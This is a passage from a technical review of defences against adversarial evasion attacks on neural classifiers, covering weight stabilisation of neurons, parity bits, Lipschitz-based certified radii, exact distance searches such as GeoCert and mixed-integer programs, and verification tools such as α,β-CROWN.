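In practice, some changes are possible but expensive. Gimenez and colleagues note that ready-made tools can add sections to a program, whereas removing certain imported functions requires the source code. The ℓ1 solution can take such differences into account. If changing feature i by one unit costs a_i, the divisor in the distance formula becomes the largest value of |v_i|/a_i, and the best weights are

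w*_i = a_i · sign(ĥ_i).

Features that are harder to change get larger weights, which can also change decisions. For example, if the first feature of the majority neuron is three times as hard to change as each of the others, the best weights are (3, 1, 1), and the first feature alone determines the output.

*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) identifies the extreme case, "conserved features" that an attacker cannot change individually without breaking the malicious function. The paper found such features in all three binary-feature classifiers it studied. Training against attacks on abstract features did not always protect against real attacks, but it was considerably more effective when those attacks had to leave conserved features unchanged. In the formula above, a conserved feature would have an unlimited cost and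 hence an unlimited weight, so the designer would have to set a cap.

### The average and the worst case

Raviv and colleagues consider an attacker who receives a random input and must change its classification. They regard the average distance to the decision boundary as better suited to malware detection, and the worst-case distance as more relevant to critical applications such as neuromorphic computing, which uses hardware modelled on the brain. But a malware author with several working programs can choose the one closest to the boundary, and the average is a poor guide to that program's distance.

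Raviv and colleagues used a hate-speech data set with 200 word features. A stabilised neuron with that many inputs and threshold 0 has an average ℓ1 distance of 11.3 to its boundary. However, 5.6 per cent of the possible inputs have exactly 100 votes on each side and so lie on the boundary, and a further 11.2 per cent are one flip away.

The ties are easy to remove. If the neuron outputs +1 for a tie, moving its threshold from 0 to −1 changes no decisions, because the weighted sum is always even. This raises the smallest distance from 0 to 1 and slightly raises the average. *CodNN* (Raviv, Jain and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper on protecting neurons from errors, places thresholds midway between possible sums in this way for all neurons with weights of ±1. It also notes that finding a neuron's smallest distance is NP-complete in general. Stabilisation for ℓ1 also makes this distance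 easy to find, because once the weights are ±1, it is the gap between the threshold and the nearest possible sum.

If the neuron gives one decision for some binary inputs and the other decision for the rest, no choice of weights can raise the smallest distance above 1. Raviv, Jain and colleagues proved this limit, the erasure limit described earlier, for single neurons.

### Adding a parity bit

Giving the neuron redundant information gets around this limit. The simplest method is to repeat every input, which doubles all the distances but requires n additional inputs. Raviv, Jain and colleagues showed that neurons with weights of ±1 need only one additional input, the parity bit. This is the product x₁x₂…xₙ, which is −1 if an odd number of the features are −1, and +1 otherwise.

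With the threshold midway between possible sums, the inputs closest to the boundary are 1 above or 1 below it. These two groups differ by one in the number of features that agree with their weights, so the parity bit always has opposite values in the two groups. With a weight of +1 or −1, as appropriate, the parity bit moves both groups to a distance of 2 from the boundary. All other inputs start at least 3 away, so they remain at least 2 away even if the parity bit moves them closer.

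For the three-input majority neuron, the result is

sign(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃).

The expression inside the brackets is twice the majority function's Fourier expansion, so it equals +2 or −2 for every input. All eight inputs are now at a distance of 2 from the boundary, compared with an average of 1.5 and a minimum of 1 after stabilisation alone. Erasing any one of the four entries, including the parity bit, leaves the decision unchanged. Flipping an entry changes it by 2, which can still move the input to the boundary.

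The same parity bit works for every neuron in a layer whose weights are all ±1, so it would suit a layer of stabilised neurons. For other whole-number weights, the method repeats each input according to the absolute value of its weight, which can require far more inputs.

This protection covers only damage that happens after the parity bit is computed, such as a hardware fault. If an attacker edits a malicious file before the detector reads it, the detector computes a parity bit that matches the altered features. The neuron then correctly returns the decision for those features, which is what the attacker wanted. To protect against changes to the object itself, the redundancy has to be part of the object. Raviv, Jain and colleagues imagine a stop sign with extra markings that would let a car recognise it even if a sticker covered part of it.

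## Does a guarantee for single neurons carry over to a network?

A guarantee for single neurons does not generally carry over to a network. Stabilising a neuron cannot lower its average distance to the decision boundary over uniform inputs, but the network may still become easier to attack. Choosing which neurons to stabilise therefore relies on heuristics and checks against data.

### Why the theorem stops at the first layer

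The theorem assumes inputs of +1 and −1, with every combination equally likely. Only first-layer neurons receive the features directly, so Raviv and colleagues stabilise only those neurons. Neurons in later layers receive the outputs of earlier layers, which are usually graded values rather than just +1 or −1.

Even if the first layer outputs only ±1, the combinations of outputs are rarely equally likely. For example, two first-layer neurons with threshold 0 and weights (3, 1, 1, 1, 1) and (3, −1, −1, −1, −1) both usually output the sign of the first feature, so they agree on 28 of the 32 inputs. If all combinations of their outputs were equally likely, they would agree on 16.

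No theorem links the first layer's average distances to the network's boundary either. When the first layer outputs only ±1, the network's boundary consists of pieces of the neurons' hyperplanes, and the later layers determine which pieces. A neuron's average distance to its whole hyperplane does not determine how far inputs lie from those pieces. *On the Expected Complexity of Maxout Networks* (2021) gives a lower bound on an input's expected distance to a whole network's decision boundary, but for randomly chosen parameters, not trained ones.

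### Sigmoid and ReLU neurons

The main 2021 experiments used sigmoid neurons, which pass the weighted sum through a smooth S-shaped function. Raviv and colleagues calculate the new weights as if the neuron's output were sign(w·x − θ), then put them into the smooth function:

1/(1 + e^−(w·x − θ)) becomes 1/(1 + e^−(w*·x − θ)).

They present this as a heuristic. A sigmoid's output is close to one of its two extremes for most inputs, so an attacker has to push an input towards the hyperplane to change the output much, and stabilisation makes this harder.

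The argument depends on the scale of the weights, although scale does not affect the output of a sign neuron. A logistic neuron with weights (4, 2.4, 2) and threshold 0 outputs 0.99 for the input (1, 1, −1). With weights (1, 1, 1), it would output only 0.73, which is well below 1. With weights (4, 4, 4), which keep the original scale, it would output 0.98.

A large distance to the hyperplane keeps a ReLU neuron's output constant only if the neuron is inactive, meaning its weighted sum is below the threshold. An inactive neuron outputs zero until a change carries the input across the hyperplane. An active neuron's output changes with any feature that has a non-zero weight, however far the input is from the hyperplane.

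The average distance of the inactive inputs cannot fall either. Because v·x averages to zero over all inputs, the inactive and active sides contribute equally to ĥ·v, so each side gets half of the guaranteed gain. For the neuron with weights (1, 0.6, 0.5) and threshold 1.5, the average distance of the seven inactive inputs rises from 1.80 to 1.93.

### Choosing which neurons to stabilise

Stabilising the whole first layer may cost too much accuracy, so Raviv and colleagues treat the choice of neurons as an optimisation problem. Let S be the set of neurons to stabilise, R(S) the robustness of the resulting network and A(S) its clean accuracy. The task is to

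maximise R(S) subject to A(S) ≥ β,

where β is the lowest acceptable accuracy. They measure A(S) on validation data, labelled examples set aside from training. Recalculating a neuron's weights needs no data, but this choice does.

A layer of 64 neurons has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible sets of neurons. Measuring R(S) for even one set is slow, because finding the smallest ℓ1 change that alters the classification of a network with binary inputs is a hard combinatorial problem. Raviv and colleagues therefore replace R(S) with a proxy, the sum of the increases in average distance of the neurons in S. Each neuron's increase, ΔR, depends only on its own weights and threshold, so the proxy does not account for the later layers.

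It also favours neurons with very uneven weights. The earlier 961-input neuron with one dominant weight has the largest gain possible for its size at threshold 0, from 1 to about 24.7, yet stabilisation changes nearly half of its decisions. If half the weights were 1 and half 0.5, the gain would be about 5.2, but stabilisation would change only about 10 per cent of decisions.

The first algorithm, Greedy Marginal Benefit (GMB), ignores this cost until the accuracy check:

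1. Calculate ΔR for every first-layer neuron.
2. Sort the neurons from the largest ΔR to the smallest.
3. Stabilise them in that order, measuring the network's accuracy after each one.
4. Stop before accuracy falls below β.

The second, Greedy Marginal Benefit per Unit Cost (GMBC), divides each neuron's gain by the accuracy it costs:

1. For each remaining neuron j, measure ΔA = A(S) − A(S ∪ {j}), the accuracy lost by adding j to the current set.
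2. If ΔA is below a small positive number, use that number instead. This keeps the ratio positive when accuracy rises.
3. Stabilise the neuron with the largest ΔR/ΔA.
4. Repeat as long as accuracy stays at or above β.

Neither algorithm is always better. Suppose three neurons have the following gains and costs, and the costs simply add up.

| Neuron | Gain in average distance | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Gain per point |
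|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.8 | 12.5 |
| B | 6 | 0.2 | 30 |
| C | 5 | 0.2 | 25 |

If the network can lose at most 0.9 points, GMB stabilises only A, for a gain of 10, while GMBC stabilises B and C, for a gain of 11. If the limit is 1 point, GMB stabilises A and B, for a gain of 16, and GMBC's gain is still 11. Raviv and colleagues suggest running both and keeping the better result. In their experiments, GMB was considerably more effective, and running both gave the same result as GMB alone.

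They also point to a known approximation guarantee for the combined algorithm. It requires R and A to be monotone and submodular (roughly, each further neuron adds less), and A to have some additional structure. The sum of gains meets the conditions on R automatically, but accuracy need not be monotone. Even if all the conditions held, the guarantee would apply to the sum of gains, not to the network's actual robustness.

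GMB fixes the order of neurons from the start, so it only has to determine how many to stabilise. If accuracy never rises as that number grows, binary search can find the answer. It checks accuracy with half the neurons stabilised, then tries fewer if accuracy is below β and more otherwise. This reduces the number of accuracy checks for k neurons from O(k) to O(log k), or from as many as 1,024 to about ten for a layer of 1,024 neurons. GMBC has no fixed order to search, because the effect of stabilising each neuron depends on which neurons are already stabilised.

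In tests on PDFRate, the running time grew about 18-fold as the layer grew from 16 to 16,384 neurons. Each check takes longer on a larger network, so the total time grows faster than the number of checks.

If accuracy is not monotone, the search can miss a better answer. Suppose accuracy after one, two, three and four neurons is 99.4, 98.9, 99.2 and 98.7 per cent, and β is 99 per cent. Binary search and the step-by-step version both stop at one neuron, although three would also meet the threshold. The chosen network still meets the accuracy requirement on the validation data.

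### Two better neurons, a weaker network

The sum of gains can be misleading, as with two neurons that have weights (3, 1, 1, 1, 1) and (3, −1, −1, −1, −1). Suppose the later layers test whether their outputs agree. Stabilising for ℓ1 changes the weights to (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, −1, −1, −1), and raises each neuron's average distance from 1.042 to 1.875. The proxy therefore predicts a total improvement of 1.67, the sum of the two gains.

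To count the flips needed to change the network's decision, let s be the sum of the last four features. Before stabilisation, the weighted sums are 3x₁ + s and 3x₁ − s. They have the same sign unless s is 4 or −4, so the neurons disagree only when the last four features are all equal. After stabilisation, the sums are x₁ + s and x₁ − s, and the neurons agree only when s = 0. The first feature doesn't affect whether the neurons agree, so only the 16 patterns of the last four features need checking.

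| Last four features | Patterns | Decision before | Flips to change it | Decision after | Flips to change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of each sign | 6 | agree | 2 | agree | 1 |
| Three against one | 8 | agree | 1 | disagree | 1 |
| All equal | 2 | disagree | 1 | disagree | 2 |
| Average | | | 1.375 | | 1.125 |

The average number of feature flips an attacker needs falls from (6 × 2 + 8 + 2)/16 = 1.375 to (6 + 8 + 2 × 2)/16 = 1.125, even though both neurons have improved.

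The accuracy constraint would rule out this case if the validation data were uniform and the original network classified them correctly. Stabilising one neuron changes 25 per cent of the network's decisions, and stabilising both changes 50 per cent. With β at 99 per cent, GMB would stop before stabilising either.

Real data may not contain the patterns whose outputs change. If the last four features were never split three against one, accuracy would stay at 100 per cent throughout. The accuracy check would then miss that inputs with two features of each sign had become vulnerable to a single flip instead of two.

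The result also depends on measuring attacks in flips. If the attacker can make any real-valued change, the same network's average ℓ1 distance rises from 0.58 to 1.25.

### A loss that accuracy cannot reveal

In another network, stabilisation reduces the ℓ1 distance to the decision boundary without changing any decisions. The network has three neurons, with weights (1, 1, 0.5), (1, 0.5, 1) and (0.5, 1, 1), all with threshold 2. It outputs +1 only if all three neurons do. Each neuron outputs +1 only when all three features are +1, and this remains true after stabilisation, when every neuron has weights (1, 1, 1).

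Each neuron's average distance rises from 2.125 to 2.25. The network's average distance falls:

| Input | Number of inputs | ℓ1 distance before | ℓ1 distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features +1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| One feature −1 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Two features −1 | 3 | 3.5 | 3 |
| All features −1 | 1 | 5.4 | 5 |
| Average | | 2.61 | 2.25 |

For the input (1, 1, −1), the first neuron's weighted sum is 0.5 short of the threshold, and the other two are 1.5 short. An attacker has to bring all three sums up to the threshold, so the distance is 1.5. After stabilisation the neurons are identical, and a change of 1 brings them all to the threshold. The original network was harder to attack because its neurons depended on the features in different proportions.

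No accuracy check on binary inputs can detect this loss, whatever the data or the value of β. A designer would have to measure the network's robustness directly, and the proxy is meant to make that unnecessary.

### The missing condition

A guarantee for single neurons carries over to a network if we replace each neuron's average distance with the smallest distance from each input to any neuron's boundary. Suppose the first layer outputs only ±1 and every neuron in it has a boundary at least r away from an input x. Then no change to x smaller than r can alter any first-layer output, so the network's boundary is also at least r away from x.

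This condition guarantees a minimum distance for the new network, but it doesn't guarantee that the distance is larger than the old network's. In the three-neuron example, the smallest neuron distance rises from 1.75 to 2.25 on average, while the network's distance falls. To guarantee that the network's distance doesn't fall at any input, the smallest neuron distance after stabilisation would have to be at least as large as the network's distance before stabilisation at every input.

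Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, proved a corresponding result for ReLU networks with any number of layers. As long as no ReLU switches on or off, the whole network is linear in the original input, and the distance formula for a single neuron applies. They calculate two distances for each input:

- d_B, the distance to the nearest hyperplane at which any hidden neuron switches;
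- d_D, the distance to the nearest decision boundary of the linear classifier that the network matches around that input.

The smaller of d_D and d_B is a lower bound on the distance to the network's decision boundary. If d_D is no larger than d_B, then d_D is the exact distance. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) proves a similar bound.

The guarantee depends on the minimum distance across all hidden neurons, so one nearby hyperplane is enough to make it small. In a layer of 64 stabilised neurons with 200 inputs each and threshold 0, 5.6 per cent of input vectors lie exactly on any given neuron's boundary. If the neurons behaved independently, about 98 per cent of input vectors would lie on at least one boundary. Croce and colleagues found that ordinarily trained networks gave no meaningful guarantees for a similar reason, so they trained networks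 to increase the distances to both the hyperplanes and the decision boundary. Croce and Hein later did the same for several norms.

Stabilisation does not enforce this condition. Changing the first layer also moves the hyperplanes of later neurons, because it changes their inputs. Sigmoid networks need a different condition, because any change to a feature with a non-zero weight alters a sigmoid's output slightly. A proof has to bound how fast the class scores can change.

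### What other weight edits prove

Most other methods that edit a trained network and come with proofs guarantee its behaviour on inputs that the designer selects. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a small ReLU network that has one input. The network outputs 0.25 at −1.5 and −0.25 at −0.5, and the designer wants both outputs to be between −0.1 and 0.1. The method requires every ReLU to stay on or off at each of these points. If it edits the weights of only one layer, along with the biases of that layer and later ones, the outputs are linear in the edited parameters. A linear program can then find a small edit that meets these constraints. In the example, it changes one weight from −1 to −0.4 and one bias from −0.5 to −0.2, which gives outputs of 0.1 and −0.1.

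The method can also cover every point in a region, given a list of the region's corners. The earlier *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) finds the smallest edit to a single layer that meets such a requirement, or proves that none exists, but it changes the network's architecture.

The ℓ∞ changes around a CIFAR-10 image form a box with 2^3,072 corners, too many to list. In *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, Tao and Thakur (2024) instead bound each layer's outputs over the whole box. They write these bounds as linear constraints on the new parameters, so a linear program can again find an edit.

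They tested this on 50 fog-corrupted CIFAR-10 images that a network had misclassified. After the edit, the network provably classified all 50 correctly under every ℓ∞ change of up to 0.5/255, half a brightness step. Stabilisation cannot give individual inputs such a guarantee. On the ordinary test set, however, the edit reduced clean accuracy from 79.24 to 75.25 per cent and the share of images with certified robustness from 75.77 to 71.45 per cent.

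*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) tries to avoid such side effects by adding a small patch network that corrects one region and leaves the outputs for distant inputs unchanged. It claims that its repairs always work and that its method finds a repair whenever one exists. Tao and Thakur report that later work disproved both claims.

For language models, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, edit the layer just before the final classification layer. Their algorithm solves a series of optimisation problems based on linear approximations, until every repaired example has at least a chosen score gap. They then certify an ℓ2 radius of

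score gap / (2L),

where L is an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant of the last two layers. This radius applies to the numbers entering the edited layer, not to the text. Replacing one word may change those numbers by more than the radius, and the certificate does not limit how much the earlier layers can amplify a change.

*Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) enforces constraints on a network's gradients, which describe how its outputs respond to small changes in the input. These constraints also differ from a guarantee on distance to a decision boundary.

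Some papers report higher accuracy under attack without proving a guarantee. *A constrained optimization approach to improve robustness of neural networks* (2024) fine-tunes trained image classifiers and reports significant improvements with as few as ten attacked examples. *DeepProv* (2025) modifies selected neurons. On MNIST, doing this in the first layer raised one network's accuracy under the fast gradient sign method from 5.3 to 63.7 per cent, while clean accuracy fell only from 97.7 to 97.5 per cent. Modifying the next layer raised accuracy under attack to only 10.8 per cent. The first layer may therefore be a good place to intervene, although a stronger attack could lower these figures.

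Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Edit at your own risk*, found that editing a network for other purposes tends to make it less robust to shifts in the data, by an amount that depends on the editing method and the layer. As a compromise, they propose mixing the old and edited weights of one layer.

Stabilisation allows a similar compromise. Moving a neuron's weights a fraction α of the way to their ℓ1-stabilised values leaves the largest weight unchanged and achieves at least a fraction α of the guaranteed gain. For the neuron with weights (3, 1, 1, 1, 1), moving a tenth of the way gives weights in the proportions (1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4). The average distance rises from 1.042 to 1.075, and no decision changes. But doing the same to both neurons in the network that tests for agreement lowers its average ℓ1 distance from 0.58 to 0.55, so even small steps that preserve every decision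 need to be checked on the whole network.

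## What distances can be guaranteed for a whole network?

Making neurons stable cannot guarantee that a network's decision boundary moves away from its inputs, so a guarantee needs a proof that covers all the network's layers. The proof that takes the least computation starts from the score gap and converts it into a distance using a bound on how fast the scores can change.

### From a score gap to a distance

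Let F(x) be the list of class scores for an input x, and let L be the network's Lipschitz constant in ℓp. For every input and every change δ,

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖_p ≤ L‖δ‖_p.

Suppose the network picks class y with a score gap of m, and let j be any other class. A change δ alters the scores of y and j by some amounts a and b. To bring the two classes level, |a − b| must be at least m. Hölder's inequality gives

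|a − b| ≤ 2^(1/q) · (|a|^p + |b|^p)^(1/p) ≤ 2^(1/q) · L‖δ‖_p.

So no change smaller than

m / (L · 2^(1/q))

can alter the decision, and this is a certified radius. The factor 2^(1/q) is 1 in ℓ1, √2 in ℓ2 and 2 in ℓ∞. In ℓ∞, one score can fall by the full L‖δ‖ while the other rises by as much. In ℓ1, the two changes have to share that total. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, also states the certificate for general norms.

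If the earlier network, with scores 5, 3 and 1, has a Lipschitz constant of 4 in ℓ2, the certified radius is 2/(4√2) ≈ 0.35. Multiplying the last layer by ten raises the gap from 2 to 20 and the constant from 4 to 40, so the radius stays the same.

Using a separate Lipschitz constant for each pair of classes can give a larger radius. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) divides each score difference by its own constant and takes the smallest result. If both differences in the example change by at most 5 per unit of input distance, the radius is the smaller of 2/5 and 4/5, or 0.4.

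### Why multiplying layer constants gives tiny radii

The certificate requires an upper bound on L, and the easiest one to compute is the product of the layers' constants. In ℓ2, a layer's constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weights can lengthen a change in its input. ReLU and most other activation functions have a constant of 1, so they do not affect the product.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is always a valid upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, but it can be far too high. For example, a network with two inputs and two scores might multiply x₁ by 3 and x₂ by 1/3 in its first layer, apply a ReLU, then multiply the results by 1/3 and 3 in its second layer. The scalings cancel, so the scores are ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂), and the true Lipschitz constant is 1. But each layer can triple the size of some change in its input, so the product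 is 9.

For the input (3, 1), the scores are 3 and 1. With L = 1, the certificate gives 2/√2 ≈ 1.41, which is exactly the distance to the boundary x₁ = x₂. With L = 9, it gives only 0.16.

Multiplying the layers' constants assumes that the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most, and the error compounds with depth. If each of 56 layers had a constant of 1.5, the product would be about 7 billion, and a score gap of 10 would certify a radius of about one billionth.

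*LiST* (2026) notes that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. Even the exact constant would not give an ordinarily trained network large certified radii, because its decision boundary can be close to the input. In their 2026 tutorial, Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. ResNet-56, an ordinary network, has a score gap of 10.2, but this gap vanishes within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A network built with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 for the same image.

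The second network's gap must be about 0.24 × √2 ≈ 0.34, a thirtieth of ResNet-56's, yet its decision boundary is more than three times as far away. These figures also imply that ResNet-56 has a Lipschitz constant of at least 10.2/(0.07 × √2), or about 100.

### Networks built with a Lipschitz constant of 1

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, and the ℓ2 certificate is the score gap divided by √2. Dividing each layer's weights by their spectral norm meets this condition but may not enlarge the certified radius. In the two-input network, the first layer would then multiply by 1 and 1/9, and the second by 1/9 and 1. The score gap at (3, 1) would shrink from 2 to 2/9, and the certified radius would still be 0.16.

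Designers therefore use orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect a change without altering its length in any direction. No layer then shrinks the gap needlessly, and the product of the constants can be close to the true one. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to train such layers:

- A penalty during training pulls the weights towards orthogonality. They end up only close to it, so the constant is not strictly 1.
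- A formula turns unrestricted parameters into orthogonal weights. For any square matrix θ, for example, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is orthogonal.
- The training algorithm starts from orthogonal weights and makes only updates that keep them orthogonal.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) takes the last approach. Each update multiplies a layer's weights by another orthogonal matrix. Because the updates are small, a few terms of a series approximate that matrix well. Once per pass through the training data, the algorithm replaces the weights with the nearest exactly orthogonal matrix.

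Image networks usually also contain convolutions, which combine each pixel with its neighbours. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel, with the image's edges wrapped around, preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution shifts the image, so LipNeXt shifts some of its features by one position and uses only the orthogonal matrices for mixing.

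The activation function also affects the distance that can be guaranteed. ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it maps all negative values to zero, so the differences between them are lost. LipNeXt instead takes the absolute value of some entries and leaves the rest unchanged, which preserves the length of the gradient.

The training objective has to reward large score gaps, because a Lipschitz constant of 1 does not produce them by itself. One common objective penalises any gap below √2 times the target radius. For a radius of 36/255, a standard ℓ2 target, the required gap is 0.20. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* adds an extra output for a similar purpose. That output's score is the runner-up's score plus √2 · L times the target radius, so the top class scores higher than it only when the certificate holds.

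The attention layers in transformers, the networks behind today's language models, do not fit this scheme. An attention layer multiplies its input by weights that depend on the input, so its output can change arbitrarily fast. There are replacement layers with a bounded rate of change, but according to Brau and colleagues, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those certified for convolutional networks.

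### When the score is the distance

A certificate is exact if the score itself measures distance to the boundary. For two classes, let F be the difference between their scores, so the boundary is where F = 0. If F has a Lipschitz constant of 1, then |F(x)| is never more than the distance from x to the boundary, and it is less wherever F changes more slowly than that distance does.

In a signed-distance classifier, F equals the distance to the boundary on one side and minus that distance on the other. The simplest example is a single neuron whose weighted sum, measured from the threshold, is divided by ‖w‖₂. For the neuron with weights (2, −1, 2), ‖w‖₂ is 3, so a sum 6 above the threshold gives an ℓ2 distance of 2.

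Brau and colleagues show that if a network F is smooth and its gradient has length exactly 1 throughout a region around the decision boundary, then F equals the signed distance to the boundary at points near it. Further away, the two can differ, because the distance function has creases at points with more than one nearest boundary point.

A Lipschitz constant of 1 does not by itself rule out any boundary, because every boundary has a signed distance function with that constant. Certain residual ReLU networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input, can approximate any such function on a bounded region while keeping a constant of 1. This result covers networks with a single output, and the case of several outputs is open. Finding such a network by training is harder, and *LiST* reports that the strict constraint often prevents networks from reaching the large gaps that certification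 needs.

### Using the gradient at the input

A global Lipschitz constant covers the steepest place anywhere in the input space, although the scores may change much more slowly near a given input. Entesari and colleagues use the gradient at the input instead, together with a limit on how fast the gradient can change. Let m be the difference between the top score and another class's score, g the dual norm of its gradient at the input, and K the most that gradient can change per unit of distance. After a change of size t, the difference is at least

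m − gt − Kt²/2.

Setting this to zero gives the certified radius

(−g + √(g² + 2Km)) / K.

The same information can also give an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. Moving a distance t in the steepest direction reduces the difference to at most m − gt + Kt²/2. If g² is at least 2Km, this expression reaches zero at t = (g − √(g² − 2Km))/K, so the boundary is no further away than that. With m = 2, g = 1 and K = 0.2, the distance to the boundary is between 1.71 and 2.76.

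The method applies only to networks with smooth activation functions, because the gradient of a ReLU network jumps between regions. The limit K is calculated layer by layer by multiplying constants, so it can be as loose as the product bound. The certificate improves on the Lipschitz one only if K is small enough, so Entesari and colleagues also train networks to have low curvature.

Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, estimate the distance with fewer calculations. They compute the gradient once, then follow that fixed direction from the input until the two scores are equal. The length t of this path is an upper bound on the ℓ2 distance d, because it ends on the boundary. They proved that for inputs close enough to the boundary it also gives a lower bound,

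t/ρ < d ≤ t,

where ρ is a chosen number between √2 and 2. Close to a smooth boundary, the gradient at the input points almost straight at the nearest boundary point, so the path cannot be much longer than necessary. A smaller ρ gives a tighter estimate but holds in a narrower band around the boundary.

The theorem is hard to apply because nobody can compute the width of that band for a realistic network. The theorem assumes a smooth network whose gradient is never zero on the boundary, and the width depends on the smallest gradient and the largest curvature. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues instead estimated the width from test images. With ρ ≈ 1.46, they got 0.59 for MNIST and 0.13 for CIFAR-10. If the CIFAR-10 estimate is correct, an image with t = 0.10 is between 0.068 and 0.10 from the boundary.

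The lower bound t/ρ exceeded the smallest change found by other methods for only one of 852 CIFAR-10 images within the estimated band. The bound is therefore very reliable there, but it is not guaranteed. It also applies only to inputs near the boundary, so it cannot certify the large distances designers hope for.

### Exact distances for ReLU networks

Because a ReLU network's boundary is made of flat pieces, the exact distance is the distance to the nearest piece. The bound of Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein examines only the linear region that contains the input. So does the one in *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks*, which uses a closed formula and is about ten times faster to compute than earlier bounds. GeoCert, the algorithm of Jordan and colleagues, continues into neighbouring regions until it finds the exact answer:

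1. Find the region that contains the input and calculate the distance to each of its faces. A face is either a piece of the decision boundary or a border with another region.
2. Take the nearest face not yet examined. If it belongs to the decision boundary, stop, because its distance is the exact one.
3. Otherwise, cross it, add the faces of the region on the other side to the list, and return to step 2.

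In the two-input network with scores ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂), the input (3, 1) is 1 away from its region's border x₂ = 0 and 1.41 away from the decision boundary x₁ = x₂. The search crosses the nearer border first and, in the region beyond it, finds another piece of the decision boundary at distance 3.16. The nearest remaining face is x₁ = x₂, so the exact distance is 1.41. A lower bound computed from the first region alone would be 1.

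The search can end early and still give a guarantee, because the distance to the nearest unexamined face is a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary. Jordan and colleagues also use Lipschitz constants to keep the search away from regions where the score gap is too large for the boundary to be near.

Mixed-integer programming gets the same answer by a different method. It gives each ReLU a variable that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off, and writes the rest of the network as linear constraints. A general-purpose solver then searches for the smallest change that produces a tie. Forty neurons have about 10¹² on-off combinations. The solver can usually rule out most of them, but not in the worst case.

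Jordan and colleagues compared both methods with Fast-Lip, which quickly computes a lower bound, on a network with 40 hidden neurons that distinguishes handwritten ones from sevens. The table gives averages over 128 images.

| Method | ℓ∞ distance | Seconds | ℓ2 distance | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-Lip (lower bound) | 0.132 | 0.007 | 1.319 | 0.013 |
| GeoCert (exact) | 0.187 | 4.0 | 1.607 | 21.9 |
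| Mixed-integer program (exact) | 0.187 | 0.7 | 1.607 | 5.8 |

The quick bound is 71 per cent of the true distance in ℓ∞ and 82 per cent in ℓ2, and takes roughly a hundredth of the time or less to compute. With 60 hidden neurons, neither exact method finished within five minutes per image, but GeoCert still proved larger distances within that limit than the mixed-integer program did.

Neither method works for networks with smooth activation functions, because these networks have no linear regions to search. Entesari and colleagues call computing exact distances for them effectively intractable. The main experiments on Fourier stabilisation used sigmoid neurons, so even a small stabilised sigmoid network would need one of the approximate methods.

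### Relaxed bounds and current verifiers

A verifier is a program that takes a network, an input and a radius, and tries to prove that no change to the input within that radius alters the decision. Relaxed verifiers save time by replacing each neuron's exact behaviour with simpler limits that include every possible output and some impossible ones. The proof is valid if the score gap stays positive under these limits, but the network may still be safe if it doesn't, because the impossible outputs may be the only ones that close the gap.

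Suppose a network has one input x and a score gap of

1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

This equals 1.5 − |x|, so the distance from x = 0 to the boundary is 1.5. The crudest relaxation gives each neuron a separate range. If x changes by up to ε, each ReLU outputs between 0 and ε, so the gap is at least 1.5 − 2ε, which certifies a radius of only 0.75. This radius is too small because the ranges allow both neurons to output ε at once, although they can never both be active.

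A linear relaxation bounds each ReLU by a linear function of the input. On the range from −ε to ε, ReLU(x) is at most (x + ε)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (ε − x)/2. When we add the two bounds, x cancels, so the gap is at least 1.5 − ε, which certifies the full distance of 1.5. In larger networks, linear bounds also usually certify less than the full distance.

Branch and bound splits the problem into cases to recover the precision that a relaxation loses. In the example, the cases are x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0. One of the two neurons is off in each case, so even the separate ranges now certify 1.5. Splitting on every uncertain neuron makes the answer exact for a ReLU network, but the number of cases can double with each split.

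A complete verifier, which always reaches the right answer given enough time, can also measure distance. If the distance is known to lie between 0 and 2, eight runs that each halve the interval determine it to within 0.01.

The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxations with branch and bound. It runs on graphics processors and adjusts the slopes of the relaxations to make the final bound as tight as possible. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN came first, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. The competition ranked seven tools on 25 sets of problems, with equally priced hardware and a time limit for each problem.

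The problems show that verifiers have moved far beyond networks with 60 neurons. One set uses an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, although some of its problems allow changes to only one pixel. Another uses malware classifiers with up to 1.5 million parameters. Transformers remain difficult to verify. One set uses two transformers that classify CIFAR-10 images. They have only two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, and they classify roughly 60 per cent of the images correctly. The problems for these transformers allow ℓ∞ changes of only 1/255.

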